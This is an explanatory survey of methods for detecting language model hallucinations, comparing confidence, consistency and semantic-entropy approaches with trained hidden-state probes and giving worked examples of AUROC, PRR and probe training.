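# Detecting language model hallucinations: trained detectors and external verifiers compared with confidence and consistency methods

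## What is a hallucination detector, and what information can it use?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one of the likelier ones. Nothing in this procedure checks the text against the facts, so the model can produce fluent but wrong text, which researchers call a hallucination. *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that the statistical objective of pretraining, the first stage of training, leads to a model that makes errors even when the training data contain none.

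A hallucination detector is a procedure that scores how likely a model's output, or part of it, is to be a hallucination. Developers can use the score to hold back a doubtful answer, pass it to a person or start a search for evidence. Detection matters more when models work in chains. Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks, that an unfaithful intermediate result can end up in a tool or a memory store, where other agents reuse it.

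### False, or merely unsupported

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of failure. A factuality error is a claim that conflicts with the facts. A faithfulness error is a claim that lacks support in the source the model was given, such as a document it was summarising or the passages a search returned.

A claim can be true without being supported by the source text, and supported without being true. Suppose a model summarises a travel leaflet that says "Sydney is the capital of Australia" but doesn't mention when the Harbour Bridge opened. If the summary repeats that Sydney is the capital, that claim is supported but false, because the capital is Canberra. If it adds that the bridge opened in 1932, that claim is true but unsupported. A detector that works correctly should pass the claim about the capital and flag the one about the bridge if it compares the summary with the leaflet, and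 do the reverse if it compares the summary with an encyclopedia.

For this reason, Belikova and Rykov treat hallucination as a property of the whole set-up (the input, the output, the available evidence and the unit being judged) rather than a fixed property of a model. A given body of evidence can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undetermined. They also attach a date to world knowledge, which is sensible since a claim like "Taipei 101 is the world's tallest building" was true in 2005 but has been false since 2010. Their definition excludes questions, greetings and other text that cannot be true or false.

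### From a score to a verdict

Suppose a detector scores six answers. Three are hallucinations, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The other three are correct, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an answer as suspect. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two hallucinations and one correct answer, and misses the hallucination at 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three hallucinations, with the same single false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but misses one hallucination. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a hospital and a games company would probably choose differently.

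Researchers who compare detectors usually want a measure that does not depend on this choice. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The six answers above make nine pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer. The hallucinations at 0.9 and 0.7 each outscore all three correct answers, which puts six pairs in the right order. The hallucination at 0.4 outscores the correct answers at 0.3 and 0.2 but not the one at 0.6, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

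AUROC measures only how well a detector's scores rank hallucinations above correct answers. A score of 0.7 need not mean a 70% chance of error, and a detector with a good AUROC can still work poorly in practice. The example detector has an AUROC of 0.89, but at a threshold of 0.5 it catches two thirds of hallucinations and wrongly flags a third of correct answers. At those rates, among 1,000 answers of which 100 are hallucinations, it would catch about 67 hallucinations and also flag 300 correct answers, so fewer than one in five flagged answers would be a hallucination.

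A second measure, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), suits systems that discard their most suspect answers and keep the rest. In the same example, three of the six answers are correct at the start. Discarding the answer scored 0.9 leaves three correct out of five, and discarding the one at 0.7 leaves three out of four. The next answer discarded, at 0.6, is correct, so accuracy falls to two out of three. Discarding the hallucination at 0.4 then leaves only correct answers. A perfect ordering would reach that point one discard sooner, while random discarding would keep accuracy at one half on average. PRR is the detector's gain in accuracy over random discarding, divided by the perfect ordering's gain. Averaged over zero to five discards, those gains are 0.25 and 0.31, which gives a PRR of 0.82. A PRR of 0 means the detector's ordering is no better than chance, and 1 is the best possible.

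Both numbers also depend on how similar the test data is to the detector's training data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, splitting each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. This is an in-distribution test, because the test questions resemble the ones a detector learned from. In an out-of-distribution test, the answers come from another dataset, task or model, such as when a detector trained on trivia questions has to score computer code. The difference matters most for detectors that learn from examples, because other detectors have no training data for the test to differ from.

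### Where the information comes from

Detectors draw on five sources of information, alone or in combination.

The model's own probabilities take the least computation to obtain. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. Perplexity, one of the simplest detectors, averages the token probabilities over the answer and treats an improbable answer as suspect. Another method prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability of the word "False" as the score. A cruder related method prompts the model to state its confidence in words or as a number.

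A detector can also compare repeated answers to the same question. SelfCheckGPT checks whether new answers support or contradict the original. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Both methods are based on the idea that a model tends to give a different answer each time when it lacks the relevant fact. Label-free detectors use only confidence or consistency and are not fitted to answers labelled true or false.

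A detector can also use labelled answers, which are outputs that someone has already marked as correct or incorrect. A trained detector learns from these labels to tell the two apart. Many trained detectors are probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the arrays of numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. SAPLMA, a standard example, is a probe that learns to predict from hidden states whether a statement is true.

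Human ratings look similar but carry less exact information. People score answers, correct them or choose the better of two, and developers often use these judgements to train a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will approve of. But a person can prefer one answer to another when both are true or both are false, so the preference doesn't show whether either answer is true.

Finally, a detector can use evidence from outside the model, such as documents, search results, a test suite for code, or a proof checker for mathematics. Such a detector is called an external verifier. It doesn't need to be trained on labelled errors if checking the output against this evidence is enough to identify an error, as when a program fails its test.

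Most researchers, including Li and colleagues, instead sort detectors by access. A black-box detector needs only the text, a gray-box detector also needs the token probabilities, and a white-box detector needs internal signals such as hidden states. Access matters in practice because customers who use a commercial model over the internet can seldom read its hidden states. But detectors with the same access can differ in what they have learned from. The table sorts some of the detectors in *OpenHalDet* by both criteria. That benchmark has no reward models or external verifiers.

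| Source of information | Text only | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | Verbalized Confidence | Perplexity, Self-evaluation | |
| Repeated answers | SelfCheckGPT, Lexical Similarity | Semantic Entropy, LN-Entropy | EigenScore |
| Labelled answers | | | SAPLMA, PRISM |

EigenScore and SAPLMA are in the same column but have little in common. EigenScore samples several answers and measures how consistent their hidden states are, without using any information about which answers are true. SAPLMA cannot be trained without that information. SEP is harder to classify because it is a trained probe. However, it learns to predict semantic entropy, or how much the model's answers would vary, and its training uses no true-or-false labels, so it counts as label-free here.

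The results give some reason to prefer sorting detectors by source rather than by access. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, Li and colleagues found that average AUROC was almost the same for black-box (0.661), gray-box (0.665) and white-box (0.659) detectors. Scores varied widely within the white-box family. On question answering with the same model, SAPLMA reached 0.76 and EigenScore 0.64. Labels cannot fully explain this gap, because MIND, a probe whose training Li and colleagues describe as unsupervised, reached 0.78 on the same task.

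### How often current models guess

The strongest models of late 2026 still give wrong answers to questions they could have declined. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this most regularly. Its researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the *AA-Omniscience* test, which penalises wrong guesses, because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open questions, and models answer each one once, without tools. The subjects include law, health, business and software engineering.

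In October 2026 the firm reported a "hallucination rate" on this test of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. In November the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

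These figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are false. The test's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate of 11% is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, so out of every 100 questions it gave about 5 wrong answers and 37 that were partial or missing. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly at maximum effort and had a net score of 67. The net score is in effect correct answers minus incorrect ones, so Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is roughly 57% of the 21 it did not get right, a hallucination rate about five times Carbon's.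 However, Fable 5.2 gave only two to three times as many wrong answers as Carbon, and far more right ones. Leaving partial answers aside, about 7% of Carbon's definite answers were wrong, compared with about 13% of Fable 5.2's.

The rate also does not fall steadily as models improve. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy or were public, so figures from before and after are not strictly comparable. On the revised questions, the rate rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and from Argon to Carbon, although Carbon's accuracy was ten points higher than Argon's. The test also covers only factuality. It gives the model no source document, so it does not measure how often a summary departs from its source.

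### The question of labelled errors

A detector has to find the wrong answers that remain, and the sources of information it can use differ greatly in how much work they take to obtain. Probabilities and repeated answers require only computing time. Labelled errors require work by people or some trusted checker, and a new subject or a new model may require a new set. Kalai and colleagues formalized the problem as the yes-or-no question of whether a given output is valid, and they assumed a large training set of labelled responses. A developer may not have one. Textbooks and reference works contain plenty of correct statements, which can serve as positive examples, but negative examples, statements explicitly labelled incorrect, are much scarcer.

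It is unclear whether reliable detection requires examples of errors. A proof within one formal model of language shows that detection is generally impossible from positive examples alone. But perplexity, which uses no labels, reached an AUROC of 0.76 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B in Li and colleagues' tests. That is well above guessing, though still far too low for a hospital to rely on.

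## What do a model's confidence and consistency reveal, and which errors do they miss?

Perplexity, which reached 0.76 in the tests by Li and colleagues, uses numbers that the model computes anyway. Suppose a model answers in three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.36. A product shrinks as the answer gets longer, whatever the answer says: thirty tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.04. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the tokens:

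perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of token t. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1, and a higher perplexity makes an answer more suspect. The three-token answer has a perplexity of 1.41 and the thirty-token answer 1.11, so perplexity ranks the longer answer as safer, although its total probability is far lower. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this kind of averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

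Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, use two unfinished sentences to explain why false statements tend to have low probability. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so whichever one the model picks will have a low probability and a good chance of being wrong.

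Token probabilities are only loosely related to whether an answer is correct, for two reasons. Averaging them over a sentence can hide a single wrong token, such as a wrong year. They also combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Even if a model puts nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, that probability is divided between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so the probability of each phrasing understates the model's confidence in the fact.

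Confidence signals may behave differently in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights, and fitted a score that combined six confidence signals to predict correctness. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the answer tokens raised the score with reasoning off (a coefficient of +0.129) and lowered it with reasoning on (−0.176). A plausible explanation is that the model has already settled on an answer in its working, so the probability of the final tokens only shows how firmly it settled. The evidence is thin, because a signal can get a negative coefficient in a combined score even if it is higher for correct answers when used alone, and the sign did not flip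 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

### Asking the model about its answer

A model can also evaluate its own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced the standard method. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then gives it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of the token "A" is the score, called P(True). This avoids most of the wording problem because the model has only two replies to choose between. In the paper's experiments, the score improved when the second prompt also included many of the model's own attempts at the question.

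Only the plain form of P(True) works without labels. Farquhar and colleagues put up to 20 worked examples in the prompt, each labelled with whether the proposed answer was true, so they describe their version as supervised.

An even simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot because it needs no access to probabilities, but the percentages tend to be high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Scores that vary this little cannot be used to rank answers by how likely they are to be correct. The models' token probabilities may still show some uncertainty. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on MMLU-Pro,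 a set of exam questions with ten options each, and they got 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

Stronger models generally state their confidence more accurately, but the improvement is uneven. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was strongly related to accuracy, and more closely so for reasoning models. Reasoning models also gave more precise percentages, of which 61% were multiples of five, compared with 91% for ordinary chat models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The penalty for stating 90% is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Two models beat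 the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated form of random guessing, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98 out of 100 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

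An overconfident model's confidence scores can still help detect errors if they are higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For example, if answers scored at 95% are right 80% of the time and those scored at 85% are right 50% of the time, a developer can correct both figures without changing their order. But if nearly every answer is scored at 98%, correcting that figure won't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

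### Comparing an answer with new samples

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT for systems such as the original ChatGPT, whose users could see text but no probabilities. To check a passage the model has written, the method has the model write up to 20 more from the same prompt, then compares each sentence of the original with each new passage.

They compared the passages in five ways. One measures how similar the sentence is to its nearest counterpart in each new passage. Another turns the original into multiple-choice questions and tests whether the new passages lead to the same answers. A third identifies words that rarely occur across the new passages. The two that worked best assess meaning directly. One uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to classify whether one text implies or contradicts another. The other prompts a large language model with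 the question of whether the new passage supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 15 of 20 new passages fail to support a claim about where someone was born and the other five support it, the claim's score averages 0.75.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, nearly all about people, and annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The results are given as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, averaged over thresholds, so flagging at random already scores 73 out of 100. Average token probability scored 83.2, the least likely token in the sentence 87.5, the NLI version 92.5 and the prompt version 93.4. On the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that were not false throughout, random flagging scored 29.7, average token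 probability 38.9 and the prompt version 53.2.

To assess one passage, the prompt version needs 20 extra passages and, at an average of eight sentences per passage, 160 separate checks. Fewer samples are often enough. With four instead of 20, the correlation between the method's passage scores and the human ones fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding Memories* that consistency methods often take 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer. Repeated answers tend to begin alike ("The capital of Brazil is"), so they reused the computation for the shared opening. This made generation up to three times faster with no loss of AUROC.

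Customers of commercial models cannot use that trick because they do not control how the model runs. They sometimes cannot even set the temperature, which governs how randomly a model picks its tokens. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that the service it used for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 rejected any attempt to set the temperature.

### Entropy over meanings

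Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature*, deals with the wording problem by grouping the sampled answers before measuring how much they vary. The model answers the same question about ten times. An NLI model or a general-purpose language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that express it, rescaled so that all the meanings add up to 1. If the probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group serves instead, and in the 2024 tests it worked about as well. The entropy is then:

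SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c.

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into three groups by meaning, of six, three and one. The three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, whether that meaning is right or wrong.

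The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both are right, but the method put them in separate groups because the full date implies the year but not the reverse. One short answer and two long ones give an entropy of 0.64, which makes the model appear uncertain.

Semantic entropy was a clear advance in 2024, when Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of model and task, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' hidden states. The researchers made the questions harder by withholding the passages that came with some of them, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they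 had the passages.

Longer text needs an extra step because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different things. The researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. The researchers then scored the claim by computing the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

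They aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model may name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C (correct) on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next. They explicitly excluded errors that a model makes every time, for instance because its training data contain a common misconception.

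### Results on newer models

In later tests, semantic entropy's performance ranged from good to no better than chance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 for four small open models on trivia questions from TriviaQA. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven question sets.

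The immediate cause of the poor results is that the sampled answers often don't vary. In the tests by Pawar and colleagues, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, giving an entropy of zero, for 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong, depending on the question set.

Some of this, however, is due to how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, rather than testing whether the answers imply each other. This method can easily put two answers that differ by one digit in the same group, and in finance one digit is often the whole error. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy scored exactly 0.50. A variant that measures degrees of similarity and skips the grouping (Von Neumann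 entropy) scored 0.77 on the same task. On summaries of financial texts with confusingly similar names and figures, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.75. So the sampled answers did differ on these two tasks, but the grouping discarded the differences. On the other five question sets, the variant scored only 0.54 to 0.67, so the grouping cannot explain much of the weak performance there.

Token probabilities helped detect some errors that comparing the samples' meanings missed. A score based on how much the model's average token probability varies between samples had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. The score normally also uses the runner-up tokens at each position, but OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate. Among questions where all the samples agreed, wrong answers typically had higher token uncertainty than right ones on six of the seven sets. Yet between 21% and 56% of those wrong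 answers had lower token uncertainty than the median right answer. Each set had only 30 to 200 questions, and on every set the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

Correct answers can also vary. One question in the tests by Pawar and colleagues was about the size of a criminal jury. Courts in different places use 6, 7, 12 or 15 jurors, and the answer key accepts all four. If a model gives a different correct answer each time, its answers have high entropy, and a consistency method flags them.

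Agreement between samples did much better in Althoubi's tests, which used mathematics, science and general exam questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, agreement among eight samples per problem separated Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 when reasoning was on and 0.95 when it was off. Across four other question sets, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87. Entropy over the sampled answers did similarly well, and each of the study's eight models averaged between 0.83 and 0.88 across the question sets. Grouping the answers is trivial in these tests because most are numbers or option letters, which probably explains part of the contrast with GPT-5.4's results on finance.

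Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike, though, and so harder to find by resampling. Althoubi measured this with an index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of eight samples are wrong and three of those four give "12", three of the six pairs match, and the index is 0.5. In all ten comparisons (two model sizes, five question sets), the index was higher with reasoning on, by a median of 0.13. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. The index was also higher in all nine comparisons restricted to problems that both versions often got wrong, so the increase is not merely due to the reasoning version failing on different problems. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems that the model got wrong more than half the time, by a factor of 2.7.

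### Errors that repeat

Consistency methods can catch more of a model's errors when more of those errors vary, and the share that varies differs greatly between subjects. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) sorted errors by whether they persisted when the researchers changed the prompt. Most errors persisted on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular myths, while many more looked random on Med-HALT, a medical test set. High agreement can therefore coexist with a high error rate. Althoubi recounts an audit by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is only indicative, because it comes from runs that students submitted without logging the exact model version.

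In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. They put questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start from blanks and fill them in over many passes. Each model answered every question three times. If none of the three responses contained the correct answer, the question counted as a hallucination. It was a repeated error if at least two responses agreed and a varying error if all three differed.

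LLaDA, for instance, answered "baseball" all three times when asked what sport Masahito Noto plays, though he plays football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", then James Horner, then The Doors. The correct answer is Ennio Morricone. Disagreement between samples clearly signals the second error but not the first, where all three answers match.

Across the 12 combinations of model and question set, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones. This result is partly circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge. The detector's score is the share of the three pairs of answers that disagree, so it is 1 if all three answers differ, about 0.67 if two agree, and 0 if all three agree. Sorting the errors by agreement and then scoring them by disagreement almost guarantees that the varying errors score higher. The correlation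 between the agreement measure used for sorting and the detector's score was between −0.94 and −1.00.

To avoid this circularity, the researchers kept the same two groups of errors but scored them with other measures. One compared the words used in the full responses, and another compared their overall meaning. Varying errors remained easier to detect in all 12 combinations, but the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. The scores are still not fully independent of the grouping, because both come from the same three responses.

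A stricter check removed that overlap. LLaDA answered 50 questions from each dataset 18 times each, and the researchers used nine of the answers to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. On TriviaQA, the gap was about 0.3 whether measured by wording or by meaning. On HotpotQA, it was 0.14 by wording and 0.08 by meaning. On PopQA, the source of the Noto question, it was 0.07 and 0.02, which is hard to distinguish from zero with so few questions. The difference between the two kinds of error is real, but smaller than the main figures suggest, and it may not hold everywhere.

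How common repeated errors are depends on what counts as the same answer. By the study's main criterion, which compares words, they made up 59% to 77% of errors for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama. When the researchers required answers to imply each other, the share fell to between 20% and 56%. The labels also include some answers that are not hallucinations. For example, Llama replied three times that it could not determine the religion of St George's Cathedral, and the study counts this admission of ignorance as a repeated error.

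Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated its answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. This suggests that one model could help to catch errors that another repeats.

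### What a second model adds

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested that idea with a stricter definition of the errors. They took the model's most likely answer and randomly sampled 15 more. They counted an error as self-consistent only if all 16 answers meant the same thing, using the same test of mutual implication as semantic entropy. They used questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions, and left out refusals.

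In nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as the models got larger. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not extend to the much larger models of 2026. If it does, a method that relies on disagreement between samples will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve.

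Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on four models. To make the comparison fair, they built two test sets with the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors all varied. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
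|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy went from the best label-free method to slightly worse than guessing. The circularity in *The Detectability Gap* applies here too. Errors with no spread have an entropy of about zero, while some correct answers have a little more, so the correct answers look more suspect. The other rows are more informative because those detectors do not measure spread. All of them lost accuracy, including the probe, which was trained on labelled answers. So when a model repeats an error, its probabilities and hidden states also look more like those of a correct answer, though they still differ enough for the probe to reach 0.81.

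The method in the last row uses a second language model to process the first one's answer. The researchers trained one probe on each model's hidden states, then took a weighted average of the two scores. They had noticed that models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on one question set and tested on the other.

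Much of this gain may come from consulting a model with more knowledge. When Tan and colleagues checked answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on SciQ, adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to between 0.836 and 0.845. Adding Llama3.1-70B raised it to 0.879, with 85% of the weight on the Llama probe. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best results came from giving the smaller model's hidden states no weight. Consulting a stronger model can therefore help anyone checking a small model, but it is less useful to a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

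### Deciding when not to answer

Missed errors matter most in a system that is meant to decline questions when its uncertainty is high. Phillips and colleagues studied this use with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two medical question sets. A developer sets a target, such as at most 10% wrong among the answers given. The system then uses a separate set of questions to find the most permissive uncertainty threshold that meets the target, and declines any question that scores above it. The study tested whether the target still held on new questions and how many of them the system answered.

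When many answers tie at a semantic entropy of zero, a system can't lower its error rate by choosing among them. If 500 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong, answering only those 500 questions gives an error rate of 12%. The threshold can't be made stricter because all 500 have the same score, so a system with a target error rate of 5% would have to decline every question. AUROC can still be high, because it also depends on how well the score ranks the high-entropy answers, which the system would decline anyway.

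In tests of Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a substantial share of answers had almost no semantic entropy, including both correct and wrong ones. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, no score based on entropy or sequence probability could reduce the error rate to 15% while letting the model answer a worthwhile share of questions. Thresholds tuned for stricter targets let through far more errors than intended.

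Phillips and colleagues then added a probe that estimates from the hidden states whether the answer will be correct. It distinguished between answers that all had a semantic entropy of zero, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier. Neither method was consistently better. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral, but a lower one for Qwen (0.84 against 0.89), and the two tied for Gemma. Their scores were only moderately correlated, so each method caught errors that the other missed.

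A simple combination of the probe and semantic entropy generally improved both the ranking of answers and the match between target and actual error rates. Both the probe and the step that combines it with the entropy score need labelled answers. That step also learned from the same examples as the probe, which makes the combined results slightly too favourable. On MedicalQA, the hardest of the three sets, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating a probe for a model that is so often wrong.

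## How do detectors trained on labelled answers work, and what do they gain on familiar tasks?

Phillips and colleagues tested a probe that caught some errors semantic entropy missed, but it had to be trained on answers already marked right or wrong. A trained detector has to find enough extra errors to justify the work of marking those answers.

### From marked answers to a score

Suppose a developer wants to check a model's answers to trivia questions. They ask the model several thousand questions, compare each answer with an answer key, and label it 1 if it is a hallucination and 0 if it is correct. They leave out refusals such as "I don't know" because these are neither.

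The developer then records the model's hidden states for each answer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, has 80 layers, and each layer represents each token as 8,192 numbers. A 20-token answer therefore produces about 13 million numbers, far more than a small classifier can use. Most probes read only one layer, and either take the last token or average over all the answer's tokens. This leaves a single list of 8,192 numbers, called h. The simplest probe is a logistic classifier:

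p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ turns that sum into p, the estimated probability that the answer is a hallucination. For example, if h had only three numbers, (2, 1, 0.5), with weights of (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and b = −0.4, the sum would be 1.3 and p would be about 0.79.

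Training means finding the weights that make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is the label and the sum runs over all the training answers. An answer with p = 0.79 adds 0.24 to the loss if it really is a hallucination and 1.54 if it is correct. Developers usually add a penalty for large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise memorise its training answers.

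Once trained, a detector scores a new answer by taking one weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes anyway. When Li and colleagues timed detectors on a small open model, SAPLMA took about 5 seconds per 100 answers. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT took 441 seconds, mostly because it needs five extra answers to each question.

A probe's performance depends on which layer it reads. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, trained separate probes on individual layers of Llama-3.3-70B, using HaluBench, a set of responses marked as pass or fail. A probe on a layer 20% of the way through the model had an AUROC of 0.74, and one on a layer 85% of the way through had 0.90.

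Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced SAPLMA, the standard detector of this kind, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained it on true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventions, animals and chemical elements. Later researchers use the name for slightly different probes. Li and colleagues' version is a small neural network that reads the last layer, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu's is a logistic classifier that reads the last token at whichever layer works best.

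A good score doesn't prove that Azaria and Mitchell's probe finds something like knowledge of a lie, though their paper's title suggests that it does. If a model is bad at questions about minor footballers, for example, a probe can learn to flag every answer about one. This works nearly as well as recognising falsehood on more questions of the same kind, but it may not help with a different subject.

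### Reading the text, or scoring every word

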